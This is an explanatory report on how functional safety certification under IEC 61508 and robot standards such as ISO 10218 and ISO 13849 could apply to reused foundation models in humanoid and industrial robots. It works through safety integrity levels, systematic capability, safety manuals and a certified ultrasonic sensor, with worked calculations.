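# Lessons from functional safety certification for certifying reused AI components

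## What functional safety certification certifies, and the problem of reused AI models

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on an electrical or electronic system working correctly when danger arises. The main international standard for it is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998. Manufacturers develop a sensor, a controller or an operating system to this standard, usually have an outside body assess it, and sell it to companies that build it into many kinds of machines. AI developers now distribute foundation models in a similar way. These are large models trained on broad data and reused, with or without adaptation, in many products, including robots that work near people.

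In April 2026, the chip company NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7, an open model that controls humanoid robots, under a licence that allows production use in material handling, packaging and inspection. Suppose a second company fine-tunes the model by training it further on recordings of one robot doing one job. A third company then installs the robot in a packing hall where workers walk past. The third company is the integrator, which builds a component into a system and is responsible for that system's safety. It needs to know which safety claims it may take over from NVIDIA and which it must establish itself.

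In the model card (the information sheet that accompanies a published model) for *GR00T N1 2B*, an earlier version of the model, NVIDIA warns that it neither tested the model for critical applications requiring functional safety nor intended it for them. Anyone who uses it in such applications does so at their own risk and has to add the guardrails. Such a card gives an integrator no functional safety claim to rely on. Makers of industrial safety components, by contrast, give their customers a graded claim with written conditions.

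### Hazards, safety functions and safe states

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a national edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, reproduces the main definitions from IEC 61508. Harm is physical injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving robot arm. A hazardous event is one that may result in harm, such as the arm swinging while a worker stands within reach. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable before a machine can be called safe.

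Functional safety is narrower than "AI safety" as model developers often use the phrase. Test results on biased or offensive answers give the integrator no evidence about the risk of a machine crushing someone's hand, though they may matter a good deal in other settings.

A safety function protects against one specified hazardous event by bringing a machine to a safe state or keeping it there. In a safe state, the hazard is under control, but the state itself differs from machine to machine. The drive manufacturer Nidec points out in *Machine safety functions in variable speed drives* (2017) that removing the motor's torque makes most machines safe, but a hoist can then move under gravity, so it needs further measures. A humanoid robot on two legs has a similar problem, because it may fall on someone when its motors lose power.

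Engineers usually divide a safety function into sensing, deciding and acting. In an example from *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024), instruments measure the pressure in a vessel, a programmable controller compares it with a limit, and a valve shuts. On the packing robot, the equivalents could be a laser scanner, a safety controller and brakes.

Functional safety is only one part of safety. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A thermal sensor that cuts the power in time is functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation may protect against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to anything. *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), also excludes fire walls, spill barriers and evacuation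 procedures. Ordinary control systems are mostly excluded too, with one relevant exception. A control function is within scope when safety depends on it operating continuously in normal use, as in many machines.

The integrator's design therefore determines whether the model performs a safety function. If a scanner stops the robot whenever a worker comes close, regardless of what the model commands, the model is not part of that safety function. If the integrator relies on the model to detect the worker and steer the robot around them, the model is performing a safety function for as long as the robot runs.

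### Random and systematic failure

A safety function can fail because something broke or because somebody made a mistake. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* gives the standard's definition of a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from hardware degradation. For example, a relay contact may weld shut or a capacitor may dry out. With enough identical units in service, engineers can estimate the rate of such failures and use it in calculations.

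A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or use, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation removes it. If a controller's specification omits the possibility that a vessel might be filled from both ends, every copy of the controller will mishandle that case, including an identical one installed as a backup.

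Software shifted the discipline's focus from the first kind of failure to the second. Lundteigen recounts that before the 1980s, engineers built safety logic from electromechanical relays, and many distrusted the programmable controllers that came next. They found software less transparent. Its faults could stay hidden until a particular operating condition triggered them, and it was easy to modify, so each change might introduce a new fault. IEC 61508 grew out of the industry's effort to use programmable systems despite those objections.

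The same objections apply to foundation models with more force. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not wear out. When a model on sound hardware classifies a crouching worker as a box, the cause is its training, its design or how it is used, so the failure is systematic. Many models also choose among likely outputs partly by chance, so the same image can lead to a good action one time and a bad one the next. Although such failures look random, they do not come from degraded hardware, and a failure rate measured at one site need not hold at another where people crouch more often.

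### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades the dependability of a safety function in four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has a numerical target, and the measure used depends on how often the function has to act. If that is less than once a year on average (low-demand mode), the target applies to the PFD, the average probability that the function fails when called on. If it is once a year or more (high-demand mode) or continuously (continuous mode), the target applies to the PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour.

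| SIL | Low demand: PFD | High demand or continuous: PFH |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to under 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to under 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to under 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ |

A worked example from Lundteigen shows where a SIL comes from. Analysts expect the pressure in a tank to exceed its design limit once in 5 years if nothing intervenes. The plant's owner will tolerate this once in 10,000 years. The risk reduction factor is the first frequency divided by the second:

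(1/5) ÷ (1/10,000) = 2,000

If a single safety function has to supply the whole reduction, it may fail at most once in 2,000 demands. That is a PFD of at most 0.0005, which falls in the SIL 3 row. The owner could also split the reduction between two protections. If the safety function has a PFD of 0.01 and a separate device fails at most 5 times in 100 demands, their combined PFD is at most 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, provided that no single fault can disable both. The safety function then needs only SIL 2. Neither option includes a margin for uncertainty in the estimates.

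If the same sensor, controller and valve protect a tank where excess pressure arises once in 50 years, and the tolerable frequency stays the same, the factor drops to 200 and the required PFD rises to 0.005, which is SIL 2. The SIL depends on facts about the site rather than the equipment, namely the hazard, how often it arises and what other protection is in place.

According to a note in the standard's definition of SIL, which the OPC Foundation reproduces in its online reference, a SIL is not a property of a system or component. A "SIL 3 system" is one potentially capable of supporting safety functions up to SIL 3. Omron warns that a design made entirely of components quoted as suitable for a given SIL may still fail to meet that SIL, for instance because someone installed one of them incorrectly. Calling a foundation model "SIL 2" would therefore be as imprecise as calling a valve "SIL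 2". A developer could at most claim that its model is fit to support certain functions up to some level, under stated conditions.

For the packing robot the right-hand column applies, because workers will trigger the protective stop many times a day. SIL 2 there means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or roughly 114 years of uninterrupted running. (Machinery designers may instead use ISO 13849, which grades safety functions in performance levels from a to e.)

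Meeting the PFD or PFH target is only part of meeting the SIL. These measures do not capture every type of failure, and Lundteigen explains that SILs also set how much effort must go into hardware architecture, software, procedures and tools. This matters particularly for AI because a model's weights never break, so a model on reliable hardware might easily satisfy a calculation of random failures and still fail to see the worker.

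### What a certificate is and who issues it

A functional safety certificate is a declaration, normally from a third party, that a product complies with the relevant parts of a standard. The best-known issuers are exida and the companies of the German TÜV group. National accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, may check issuers' competence and impartiality, but accreditation is voluntary. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), a guide from an industry group, notes that the word "certificate" has no protection, so anyone can write a certificate on any subject.

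IEC 61508 requires an independent assessment but not a certificate. It also requires suppliers to provide a safety manual with every component they offer as compliant, stating the conditions under which that claim holds. A component without this manual does not comply, even if it has a certificate. Intertek sells these assessments, but its *What IEC 61508 Certificates Really Mean* (2026) acknowledges that there is no single worldwide scheme, that issuers interpret the standard differently, and that some buyers discover what the assessor left out only during bidding or midway through a project. Intertek considers a certification useful only if it is specific to a function, a SIL and a usage.

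Anyone relying on a certificate should check exactly what it covers. The 61508 Association's guide says a certificate should identify the hardware and software versions it covers, the safety functions assessed, the highest safety integrity level they can support, the limits of the assessment and the accompanying safety manual. The guide gives the example of a level sensor that relies on software. If the manufacturer asks the assessor to leave out the software requirements, the assessor should not issue a certificate, because the sensor as a whole has not been shown to comply. By the same reasoning, a certificate for a robot's computer and brakes would be of little use if the robot also needed an unassessed model to detect people. Developers that replace their model every few months would also have difficulty, because a certificate applies to specific software versions.

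Assessors still use the 2010 second edition of the standard. Voting on part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new text clarifies how far the standard applies to AI. It also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability a component has achieved. Systematic capability is a grade from 1 to 4 for how far a component's development guards against systematic failure.

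### How companies reuse models, and who knows what

Component certification has to work with knowledge that is split between the manufacturer and the integrator. The manufacturer knows the component's design, failure data and intended application, but has no direct knowledge of the surrounding system, the site, or the staff and equipment available for testing and maintenance. The integrator knows those things but, as the 61508 Association observes, usually does not know the component's design in detail. Knowledge about foundation models is split in a similar way, but who knows what depends on how the model is reused.

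In the simplest form of reuse, the integrator's software sends text or images to the developer's servers over an interface and receives an output. The developer has the weights, the training data and the internal test results, and it controls which version of the model runs. The integrator has the instructions it wrote, the hazard analysis and the record of what happened on site, but it can test the model only through the interface. The developer may never learn that the requests come from a robot.

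A company that downloads and fine-tunes a model holds more of the relevant knowledge itself. It has the model file, so it can keep that version for years, test it as often as it likes and change it. It knows which examples it added, but not what went into the original training unless the developer publishes that. It may also be the only party able to say what the fine-tuned model is for. For example, one model card on Hugging Face, *GR00T N1.7*, describes a version for a particular pair of robot arms with three cameras. Its makers intend it for research and evaluation on block manipulation, box packing and cable charging, and treat use on any other robot as out of scope unless the model is fine-tuned further. These are recognisable conditions of use, but there is no accompanying safety claim for them to limit.

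Robot policies, the programs that turn what a robot perceives into movement, involve the longest chain of reuse. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes the first model in NVIDIA's GR00T series. The software converts camera images and a written instruction into tokens, the small units that such models process. A pretrained vision-language model, first built to answer questions about pictures, interprets these tokens. A second network, trained to generate motion, then produces a rapid stream of motor actions.

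In GR00T N1.7 that part is Cosmos-Reason2-2B. The model card for NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2* lists Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as its base. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* is a version of GR00T N1.7 fine-tuned to make a humanoid from another Chinese company, Unitree, pick up an apple and put it down. Alibaba knows how it trained the first model, NVIDIA knows what it added, Unitree knows the robot's motors and brakes, and only the integrator knows who will be standing next to the robot.

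Test results for a base model do not automatically apply further down this chain. An independent developer who adapted GR00T N1.7 to the same humanoid reports on Hugging Face that the base model succeeds about 0% of the time on that robot without fine-tuning. The developer left the vision-language part unchanged and trained only the parts that generate motion. Any tests NVIDIA ran on other robots could not have covered the behaviour the integrator would rely on, because that behaviour did not exist until the developer trained it. A company that buys a certified controller also adapts it by configuring it for the job, but within limits that the manufacturer assessed and documented beforehand.

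## How IEC 61508 lets a certified component be reused

IEC 61508 calls a component a "compliant item" if a supplier has developed it to the standard so that other companies can build it into safety functions. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) explains that these items can be used across industries, so the same controller may be installed in a refinery, a crane and a packing robot. The supplier therefore attaches conditions to its claim of compliance, and each integrator has to show that its own machine meets them.

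### From assumed requirements to a certificate

Suppliers usually design a component before they know who will buy it. They have to assume what integrators will need, such as a certain accuracy, response time and temperature range, and the highest SIL of the functions the component will support. They use these assumptions to specify an element safety function, which is the component's own task within a larger safety function. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) gives the example of a temperature sensor that measures from 0 to 100 °C, to within 2 °C, and reports the reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. The manufacturer can test this in its own laboratory. It makes no claim that a particular reactor will stay below its temperature limit, because that also depends on where the sensor sits, what the controller does with the reading and whether a valve closes in time.

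A comparable function for a foundation model might be to use images from a given camera, in a given range of light, to report any adult within three metres of the robot within a fifth of a second. An assessor could not derive a pass or fail criterion from the intended uses on the GR00T model cards, such as box packing.

Once the specification is written, the supplier works through design, implementation, integration and validation, and records the checks it makes at each stage. The standard's tables grade the techniques by SIL. Lundteigen explains that some are mandatory and others are "highly recommended", meaning a developer has to explain why it left one out. Techniques are also expected to be applied more thoroughly at higher SILs. For example, documenting each development step is mandatory at every SIL, but a basic form is enough at SIL 1 and SIL 2, while SIL 4 requires the most effective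 form.

An assessor who took no part in the development then examines the evidence and, if satisfied, usually issues a certificate. Reeve acknowledges that this takes some qualitative judgement. Intertek advises buyers to ask for the assessment report as well as the certificate, and to check that the assessor examined both random hardware failure and how well the supplier guarded against systematic failure. A component can do well on one and badly on the other.

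### Random failure and hardware fault tolerance

For random failure, the supplier publishes failure rates and sorts them by effect. A safe failure brings about the safe state when nobody needed it, as when a broken wire stops a robot. A dangerous failure prevents the safety function from working. The device's self-tests catch some dangerous failures within seconds, while others stay hidden until a technician tests the device or a real emergency arises. The safe failure fraction (SFF) is the share of all these failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected:

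SFF = (λS + λDD) ÷ (λS + λDD + λDU)

Here λS is the rate of safe failures, λDD the rate of dangerous failures that the self-tests detect, and λDU the rate of dangerous failures that they miss. Lundteigen adds two restrictions. A detected dangerous failure counts only if staff can deal with it before a hazardous event develops, or if detecting it forces the machine into the safe state. A safe failure counts only if it leads to the safe state.

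Reeve's sample data sheet for a position sensor gives rates that amount to 2.8 safe failures per million hours, 3.2 detected dangerous failures and 2.1 undetected ones. The SFF is therefore 6.0 ÷ 8.1, or 74%.

How far an integrator can rely on such a device also depends on its type and on the hardware fault tolerance of the arrangement it is part of. A type A device is simple enough that engineers know all its failure modes, can predict how it behaves when it fails, and have enough failure data. Any other device is type B. Valves and switches are generally type A, while controllers are usually type B because nobody can list with certainty all the ways their hardware and software might fail. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous faults the arrangement can contain and still work. For example, two transmitters tolerate one fault if either can trigger the shutdown. The table shows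 the highest SIL the standard allows for each combination.

| SFF | Type A, no fault tolerated | Type A, one fault tolerated | Type B, no fault tolerated | Type B, one fault tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | Not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60% to under 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to under 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

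These limits apply in addition to the PFD or PFH calculation that the integrator has to do. Lundteigen describes them as brake pads on the industry's trust in such calculations. If a supplier quotes failure rates that are too optimistic, the calculation can make a single device look adequate when experience would show otherwise. Reeve's position sensor has a PFD of 0.0094, which falls within the SIL 2 range, but under the limits a type B device with an SFF of 74% can support only SIL 1 on its own.

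All these figures describe hardware, so for a foundation model they would cover the processor and memory that run it, but not the weights. The SFF concerns what happens when a part breaks, so a developer whose model finds 99% of the people in a test set has not shown an SFF of 99%.

### Systematic capability and the combination rule

Systematic capability (SC) covers systematic failures, which the hardware figures leave out. A grade of SC 2 expresses confidence that a component's protection against these failures meets the requirements of SIL 2. The grade applies only to the element safety function that the supplier specified, and only when the integrator follows the safety manual. If the temperature sensor has SC 2 for measuring from 0 to 100 °C, an integrator who uses it at 150 °C cannot rely on that grade.

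Developers usually earn the grade by building the component to the standard from the start. The standard also has routes for components with a long record of use and for existing software.

The grade is not based on a failure rate. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the current text on software, states that the probability of systematic failure cannot in general be quantified. It nevertheless allows a company to claim that a safety function achieves its target failure measure if the company has met all the standard's requirements, which are based on practical experience and judgement gained in industry. The company is therefore inferring how the component will behave from how it was developed, and that inference is only as good as the experience behind it. Engineers have used conventional software in safety functions for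 decades but have no comparable history with foundation models, so a careful development process is weaker evidence of how a foundation model will behave.

An integrator who needs a higher grade than any available component offers can sometimes combine two components. Kenexis' *Systematic safety integrity what you need to know* quotes the clause that allows this. A systematic fault in one component must not defeat the safety function unless the other component also has a systematic fault. If both components have SC N and are sufficiently independent, the combination counts as SC N+1. For example, two different SC 2 sensors, either of which can stop the robot, could serve as an SC 3 subsystem.

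The standard lets an integrator raise the grade by only one step by combining components. Reeve points out that if the lowest grade among the components is N, the combination stays at N+1 however many the integrator adds. Microchip's *Rationale* adds that an integrator may not repeat the step on components that are already combined. Two SC 1 components can make SC 2, but two such pairs cannot then make SC 3.

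Reeve's example of three redundant devices shows how this differs from the hardware rule. For devices of different kinds, the hardware limit is the highest SIL that any of them supports alone, plus the number of faults the arrangement tolerates. Here the best device supports SIL 2 and the arrangement tolerates two faults, which gives SIL 4. The lowest systematic capability among the three is SC 2, so the combination reaches SC 3 at most. Both limits apply, so the integrator can claim no more than SIL 3. Additional hardware helps against parts that break, but the standard allows only limited credit for it against design mistakes.

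Independence itself needs evidence. The integrator has to carry out a common cause failure analysis, which looks for single causes that could defeat both components. It must show that interference between the components, or between them and their surroundings, is unlikely enough for the SIL in question. The clause suggests several ways to achieve this:

- use a different method of reaching the same result in each component;
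- use different types of equipment;
- avoid shared parts and services, such as a power supply, whose failure would be dangerous for both;
- avoid shared operating, maintenance and test procedures.

Two units of the same product normally stay at SC N because they share every design fault. The Kenexis article is sceptical even about combining different products, and disagrees with experts, some of them with a vendor's bias, who consider systematic failures unlikely when the devices are diverse.

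This rule would be hard to apply to two foundation models. Two robot policies fine-tuned from the same base model may both have inherited a weakness in recognising crouching people. Buying from different companies does not guarantee that the models are independent, since one company's model may be built on another's, as GR00T N1.7 is. Developers may also have trained unrelated models on much of the same internet data. Without knowing the training data and ancestry of both models, the integrator cannot complete the analysis required for the extra grade.

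### The purpose of the safety manual

In the safety manual, the supplier turns its assumptions about how people will use its component into instructions and limits for the integrator. CASS (2016), an assessment template for safety software available from the 61508 Association, also requires the manual to state the residual risks that the supplier passes on. Each claim in the manual needs evidence, which can come from the supplier's records or the integrator's own work. Without this evidence, the integrator cannot use the software in a safety-related system.

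Lundteigen's example is ABB's AC 800M controller, which TÜV SÜD has certified. Justifying every development method for each delivery would be too costly, so manufacturers such as ABB write down the methods that suit their product and have an assessor confirm them. ABB's manual lists the programming languages integrators may use. Function block diagrams are allowed for functions up to SIL 3, but sequential function charts, which describe a process as a series of steps, are allowed only up to SIL 2. ABB has also built many of its rules into the engineering software. If an engineer breaks one, the software either shows a warning or blocks the program from being loaded into the controller, depending on the rule and the SIL.

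The certificate therefore still holds when an integrator writes a program that ABB has never seen, provided the program follows these rules. A comparable tool for a foundation model would have to block any fine-tuning run that went beyond what the developer had assessed. That limit is much harder to define than a list of permitted languages, because fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour in situations that the new examples do not cover.

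### A SIL 2 function built from certified devices

Suppose an integrator has to protect a pressure vessel with a SIL 2 function in low-demand mode and has bought three certified devices: a pressure transmitter, a logic solver (the controller that makes the decision) and a valve. Lundteigen works through this case with the figures below. The integrator first proposes using one of each device, so the arrangement tolerates no dangerous fault.

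| Device | Type | SFF | Highest SIL as a single device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | B | 85% | SIL 1 |
| Logic solver | B | 95% | SIL 2 |
| Valve | A | 62% | SIL 2 |

The function fails the hardware check because of the transmitter. A larger share of the valve's failures are dangerous and undetected (38%, compared with 15% for the transmitter), but the valve passes because engineers understand much better how such a simple device fails. The integrator has to add a second transmitter, so that either one can close the valve, or install three in total and close the valve when any two agree.

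Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* explains that a subsystem's capability is a claim limit, the highest SIL that any safety function using it can claim. The certificate for a type B transmitter with an SFF of 85% may well state that it supports SIL 1 alone and SIL 2 in a pair. An integrator who sees only "SIL 2" in a brochure might install just one transmitter for a SIL 2 function, even though the certificate is correct.

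Adding the second transmitter creates more work. Reeve suggests that integrators first arrange the devices to meet the hardware limits, then check the systematic capability of each subsystem, and only then calculate the PFD. Combining two identical transmitters does not raise their systematic capability under the combination rule, so each needs SC 2 on its own. The integrator also has to consider what the pair shares, such as a pipe that could clog or an input card that could fail.

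The integrator adds up the PFDs of the sensing, deciding and acting parts, and for SIL 2 the total has to stay below 0.01. Reeve's certified position sensor has a PFD of 0.0094, so it would use up 94% of that allowance, leaving 6% for the controller and the valve.

The figure also depends on maintenance. A hidden fault that arises at a random moment between two tests remains, on average, for half the interval. Engineers therefore estimate the PFD of a single device as roughly the rate of undetected dangerous failures multiplied by half the test interval. If technicians test the position sensor once a year, or every 8,760 hours, this gives:

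0.0000021 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.009

Testing every two years would double this to about 0.018, which is outside the SIL 2 range, even though the sensor and its certificate would be the same. The supplier can state the interval it assumed, but only the plant's owner can make sure the tests happen.

With extensive field data on failures, the integrator could use another route in the standard, which does not depend on the SFF and permits a single transmitter for SIL 2 in low-demand mode. The packing robot falls under high-demand mode, where this route still requires tolerance of one fault.

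Lundteigen warns that even a perfectly reliable device is not safe if it does not suit its purpose, which none of these calculations cover. A level sensor may use a measuring principle that does not work for the liquid in the tank, or a valve's spring may be too weak to close it against the pressure. In the process industry, an independent team has to assess the finished system before start-up. It reviews a sample of the documents and checks, among other things, whether the integrator applied the safety manuals and calculated the response times. For the packing robot, such a team would want to know whether the brakes can stop the arm in time after the sensor detects a worker.

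### Checking a certificate before reuse

Integrators also face the problem that software with the same name as a certified product may differ from it. Under the CASS template, assessors compare the configuration that the certificate covers with the one the integrator proposes to use, including the exact release number. They also check that the software suits the safety function's hardware and other resources, such as networks. A certificate for an operating system may leave out the software that handles network communication, in which case an integrator who relies on that software has to find other evidence for it.

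Assessors also check that the component is compatible with the tools the integrator uses to build the final program, such as the compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions. Two compilers can produce different instructions from the same source code, so a certificate obtained with one does not automatically cover the output of the other. The safety manual and the other documents must also be in order.

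The equivalent checks for a foundation model would have to cover the exact weights file, the processor, the software that runs the model and the numerical precision of the calculations. Companies often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, so that it fits on a robot's computer. The compressed model can give different answers from the one the developer tested, even though both have the same name. An integrator that uses the model only through the developer's servers cannot make these checks itself and depends on the developer to keep each version unchanged.

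A SIL belongs to the whole safety function, so even a certificate that passes every check does not give the component one. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* reproduces a note on this from the scope of the draft third edition of IEC 61508. The note allows companies to apply the standard to part of a safety function, such as a compliant item or a tool, but rules out "a final SIL statement" for that part. Another note permits SILs for the hardware that runs AI software, whichever of the draft's three technology classes the software belongs to.

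### Conditional claims about a foundation model

The supplier of a compliant item certifies a claim of the form "if you use the component in this way, it will do this, to this grade". The integrator then produces evidence that the conditions of use hold in its own machine. The component need not be simple, and the supplier need not know its final use, but the supplier must be able to identify the conditions and the integrator must be able to check them.

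A developer might offer a model for detecting people and claim SC 2 for it with a named camera, mounted between two and three metres above the floor, in light above a stated brightness, for adults who are standing or walking. The integrator can measure the height and the light. If workers in the packing hall sometimes crouch to pick up boxes, the integrator can tell that the claim does not cover them when they crouch. It then has to fence off the area, add another sensor or choose another model. The developer does not need to know anything about the packing hall for this to work.

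The right conditions are hard to identify for an AI component. The manufacturer of a pressure transmitter knows from physics and long experience that heat, vibration and electrical interference can disrupt the device, and the standard's tables list measures against each. A vision model may fail because of a reflective floor, an unusual jacket or a combination that nobody thought to test. The developer could set a general condition that the model's inputs must resemble its training data, but an integrator who has never seen that data could not check it. Even with the data, the integrator would need a definition of "resemble" that predicts when the model fails.

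A developer could also protect itself by demanding too much of the integrator. If the safety manual required the integrator to verify the model's output in every situation that might arise on site, the integrator would have to do most of the work it had hoped to avoid by using a certified component. NVIDIA's warning for GR00T N1 2B also leaves the guardrails and the risk to the user, but it isn't misleading, because it comes with no safety claim. A certificate with equally broad conditions would be hardly more useful to the integrator than that warning, though it might look much more reassuring.

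## How robot safety standards divide the work between component, robot and workplace

The safety of a factory robot usually depends on at least three companies. One makes the scanner that detects people, another makes the robot arm, and an integrator adds a gripper, programs the task and decides where to place the equipment. Each can vouch only for what it controls. The scanner's supplier can claim that the scanner will detect a leg within a certain range and then switch off its output. The arm's manufacturer can claim that the arm will stop within a stated time and distance once that output goes off. Only the integrator can claim that nobody in a particular workplace can reach the arm while it is still moving.

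ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, follows this division. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and part 2 is for system integrators, as Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains. Part 2 covers the robot application, meaning the robot with its tool, task and layout. The same arm might move foam blocks in one factory and sheet glass in another, so its manufacturer cannot do the risk assessment for either. The scanner comes under other standards, including IEC 61508 and IEC 61496, which covers protective devices that sense people without contact.

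ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 cover safety functions on all kinds of machinery, including robots. ISO 13849 grades them in performance levels (PLs) from a to e, while IEC 62061 adapts IEC 61508 to machines and uses its SILs, up to SIL 3. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which have to detect a person standing in their path and stop before touching them. ISO 13482 covers service robots outside industry and medicine. ISO's draft *Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) is meant to replace the 2014 edition of ISO 13482.

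### What the 2025 revision changed

ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025. The 2011 editions had required PL d for safety-related control functions in general, along with a structure called category 3, in which no single fault disables the function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the new editions largely abandon this blanket rule. An annex to part 2 lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot application and gives each a default level:

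| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous machine functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Ends the hazardous functions that a protective device, such as a scanner, is meant to control | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Holds the robot to 250 mm per second or less | PL d or SIL 2 |

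A designer may depart from a default after a more comprehensive risk assessment, which also requires more documentation. The hazard can therefore determine the required level, as it did for the pressure tanks in Lundteigen's example.

The new edition of Part 1 is also more explicit. It requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, which leaves every robot manufacturer with gaps to fill, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Integrators benefit because they can ask for a named function at a stated level instead of working out what a manufacturer means by "safe stop".

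Part 1 now sorts industrial robots into two classes. Class I robots are so weak that they pose no significant hazard on a reasonable assessment, and their control functions usually need only PL b. Class II is all other industrial robots. ANSI lists a test method for the maximum force of class I robots among the main changes. The class describes the bare robot, so an integrator who fits a blade to a class I arm must still address the hazard from the blade.

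Rules for people and robots working together used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, and have now moved into ISO 10218. IDEC notes that the standard has also dropped the term "collaborative robot" in favour of "collaborative application", one that contains at least one collaborative task. An arm's manufacturer can supply functions that make collaboration possible, but whether people can safely work next to the arm depends on the job. IBF Solutions describes three types of collaboration:

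- In hand-guided control, a worker leads the robot by hand.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops before a person can reach it. The SR-1 system in Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026) does this for existing industrial robots.
- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but only within limits on force and pressure.

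The limits for power and force limiting depend on how contact happens. A hand clamped against a table cannot move away, while an upper arm that the robot bumps usually can. Force limits matter most for broad contact, such as with a padded robot arm, and pressure limits matter most for sharp edges. A force of 100 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres gives a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. If a gripper's edge concentrates the same force on one square centimetre, the pressure is ten times higher. The manufacturer can limit the force, but the pressure also depends on the gripper and the workpiece, which the integrator chooses.

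### How a control system reaches a performance level

A performance level, like a SIL, applies to a safety function. Designers using ISO 13849 reach it through a combination of structure, component reliability and self-testing.

The category describes the structure. Categories B and 1 have a single channel without automatic testing, and category 1 also requires well-tried components. Category 2 adds automatic tests to the single channel. A category 3 system keeps working after any single fault, normally because it has two channels, and a category 4 system also withstands a build-up of undetected faults.

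The standard rates the reliability of each channel by its mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD). An MTTFD of 3 to 10 years is low, 10 to 30 years is medium and 30 to 100 years is high. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that the self-tests detect. Coverage from 60% to below 90% is low, from 90% to below 99% is medium, and 99% or more is high.

A designer can make up for weakness in one of these with strength in another. In the standard's simplified method, a category 2 system with a high MTTFD needs medium coverage to reach PL d, while a category 3 system with a high MTTFD needs only low coverage, because a fault in one channel leaves the other working. The designer also has to guard against systematic failure and, from category 2 upwards, common cause failure.

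Each level corresponds to a range of PFH and through that to a SIL:

| Performance level | PFH | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| e | Under 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

Because PL d and SIL 2 cover the same range, a component supplier can state both for one device.

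### Sonair's certified ultrasonic sensor

In June 2026 the Norwegian company Sonair obtained such a certificate for the ADAR One, a sensor that locates people in three dimensions by sending out ultrasound and timing the echoes. In exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), the sensor has PL d in category 2, and a systematic capability of SC 2, which makes it suitable for functions up to SIL 2. The certificate gives failure rates per billion hours: 2,801 dangerous failures that the self-tests detect and 150 that they miss. These lead to the sensor's other figures:

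DC = 2,801 ÷ (2,801 + 150) ≈ 95%

MTTFD = 1,000,000,000 ÷ 2,951 ≈ 339,000 hours, or between 38 and 39 years

PFH = 150 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

A category 2 device with a high MTTFD and medium diagnostic coverage reaches PL d. A single sensor of this category would still seem to fall short of the blanket rule for industrial robots in the 2011 editions.

The certificate applies to hardware version 1.3.5 and software version 2.0.0, and the next surveillance audit is due in January 2027. The safety manual and the assessment reports are mandatory parts of the certification. The certified function is to detect people, body parts or hazardous objects in a protective zone so that the machine enters or stays in a safe state. According to Sonair's *ADAR One user manual*, the sensor's part in that function is to switch off its safe output. The integrator has to connect that output to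 a safety controller and to a device that removes the hazardous energy.

Sonair intends the sensor for indoor industrial sites, where it can guard mobile robots, automated forklifts, stationary machines and entry points. The manual attaches conditions that an integrator can check:

- The sensor detects legs at least 70 mm thick up to 2.5 metres away, and torsos at least 155 mm thick up to 3 metres away, with shorter ranges towards the sides. These sizes correspond to people over 14.
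- Sonair tested with cylinders wrapped in two layers of corduroy. Fur and other very soft materials absorb sound, so an integrator who expects them has to run extra tests.
- People and objects may not move faster than 5 metres per second relative to the sensor.
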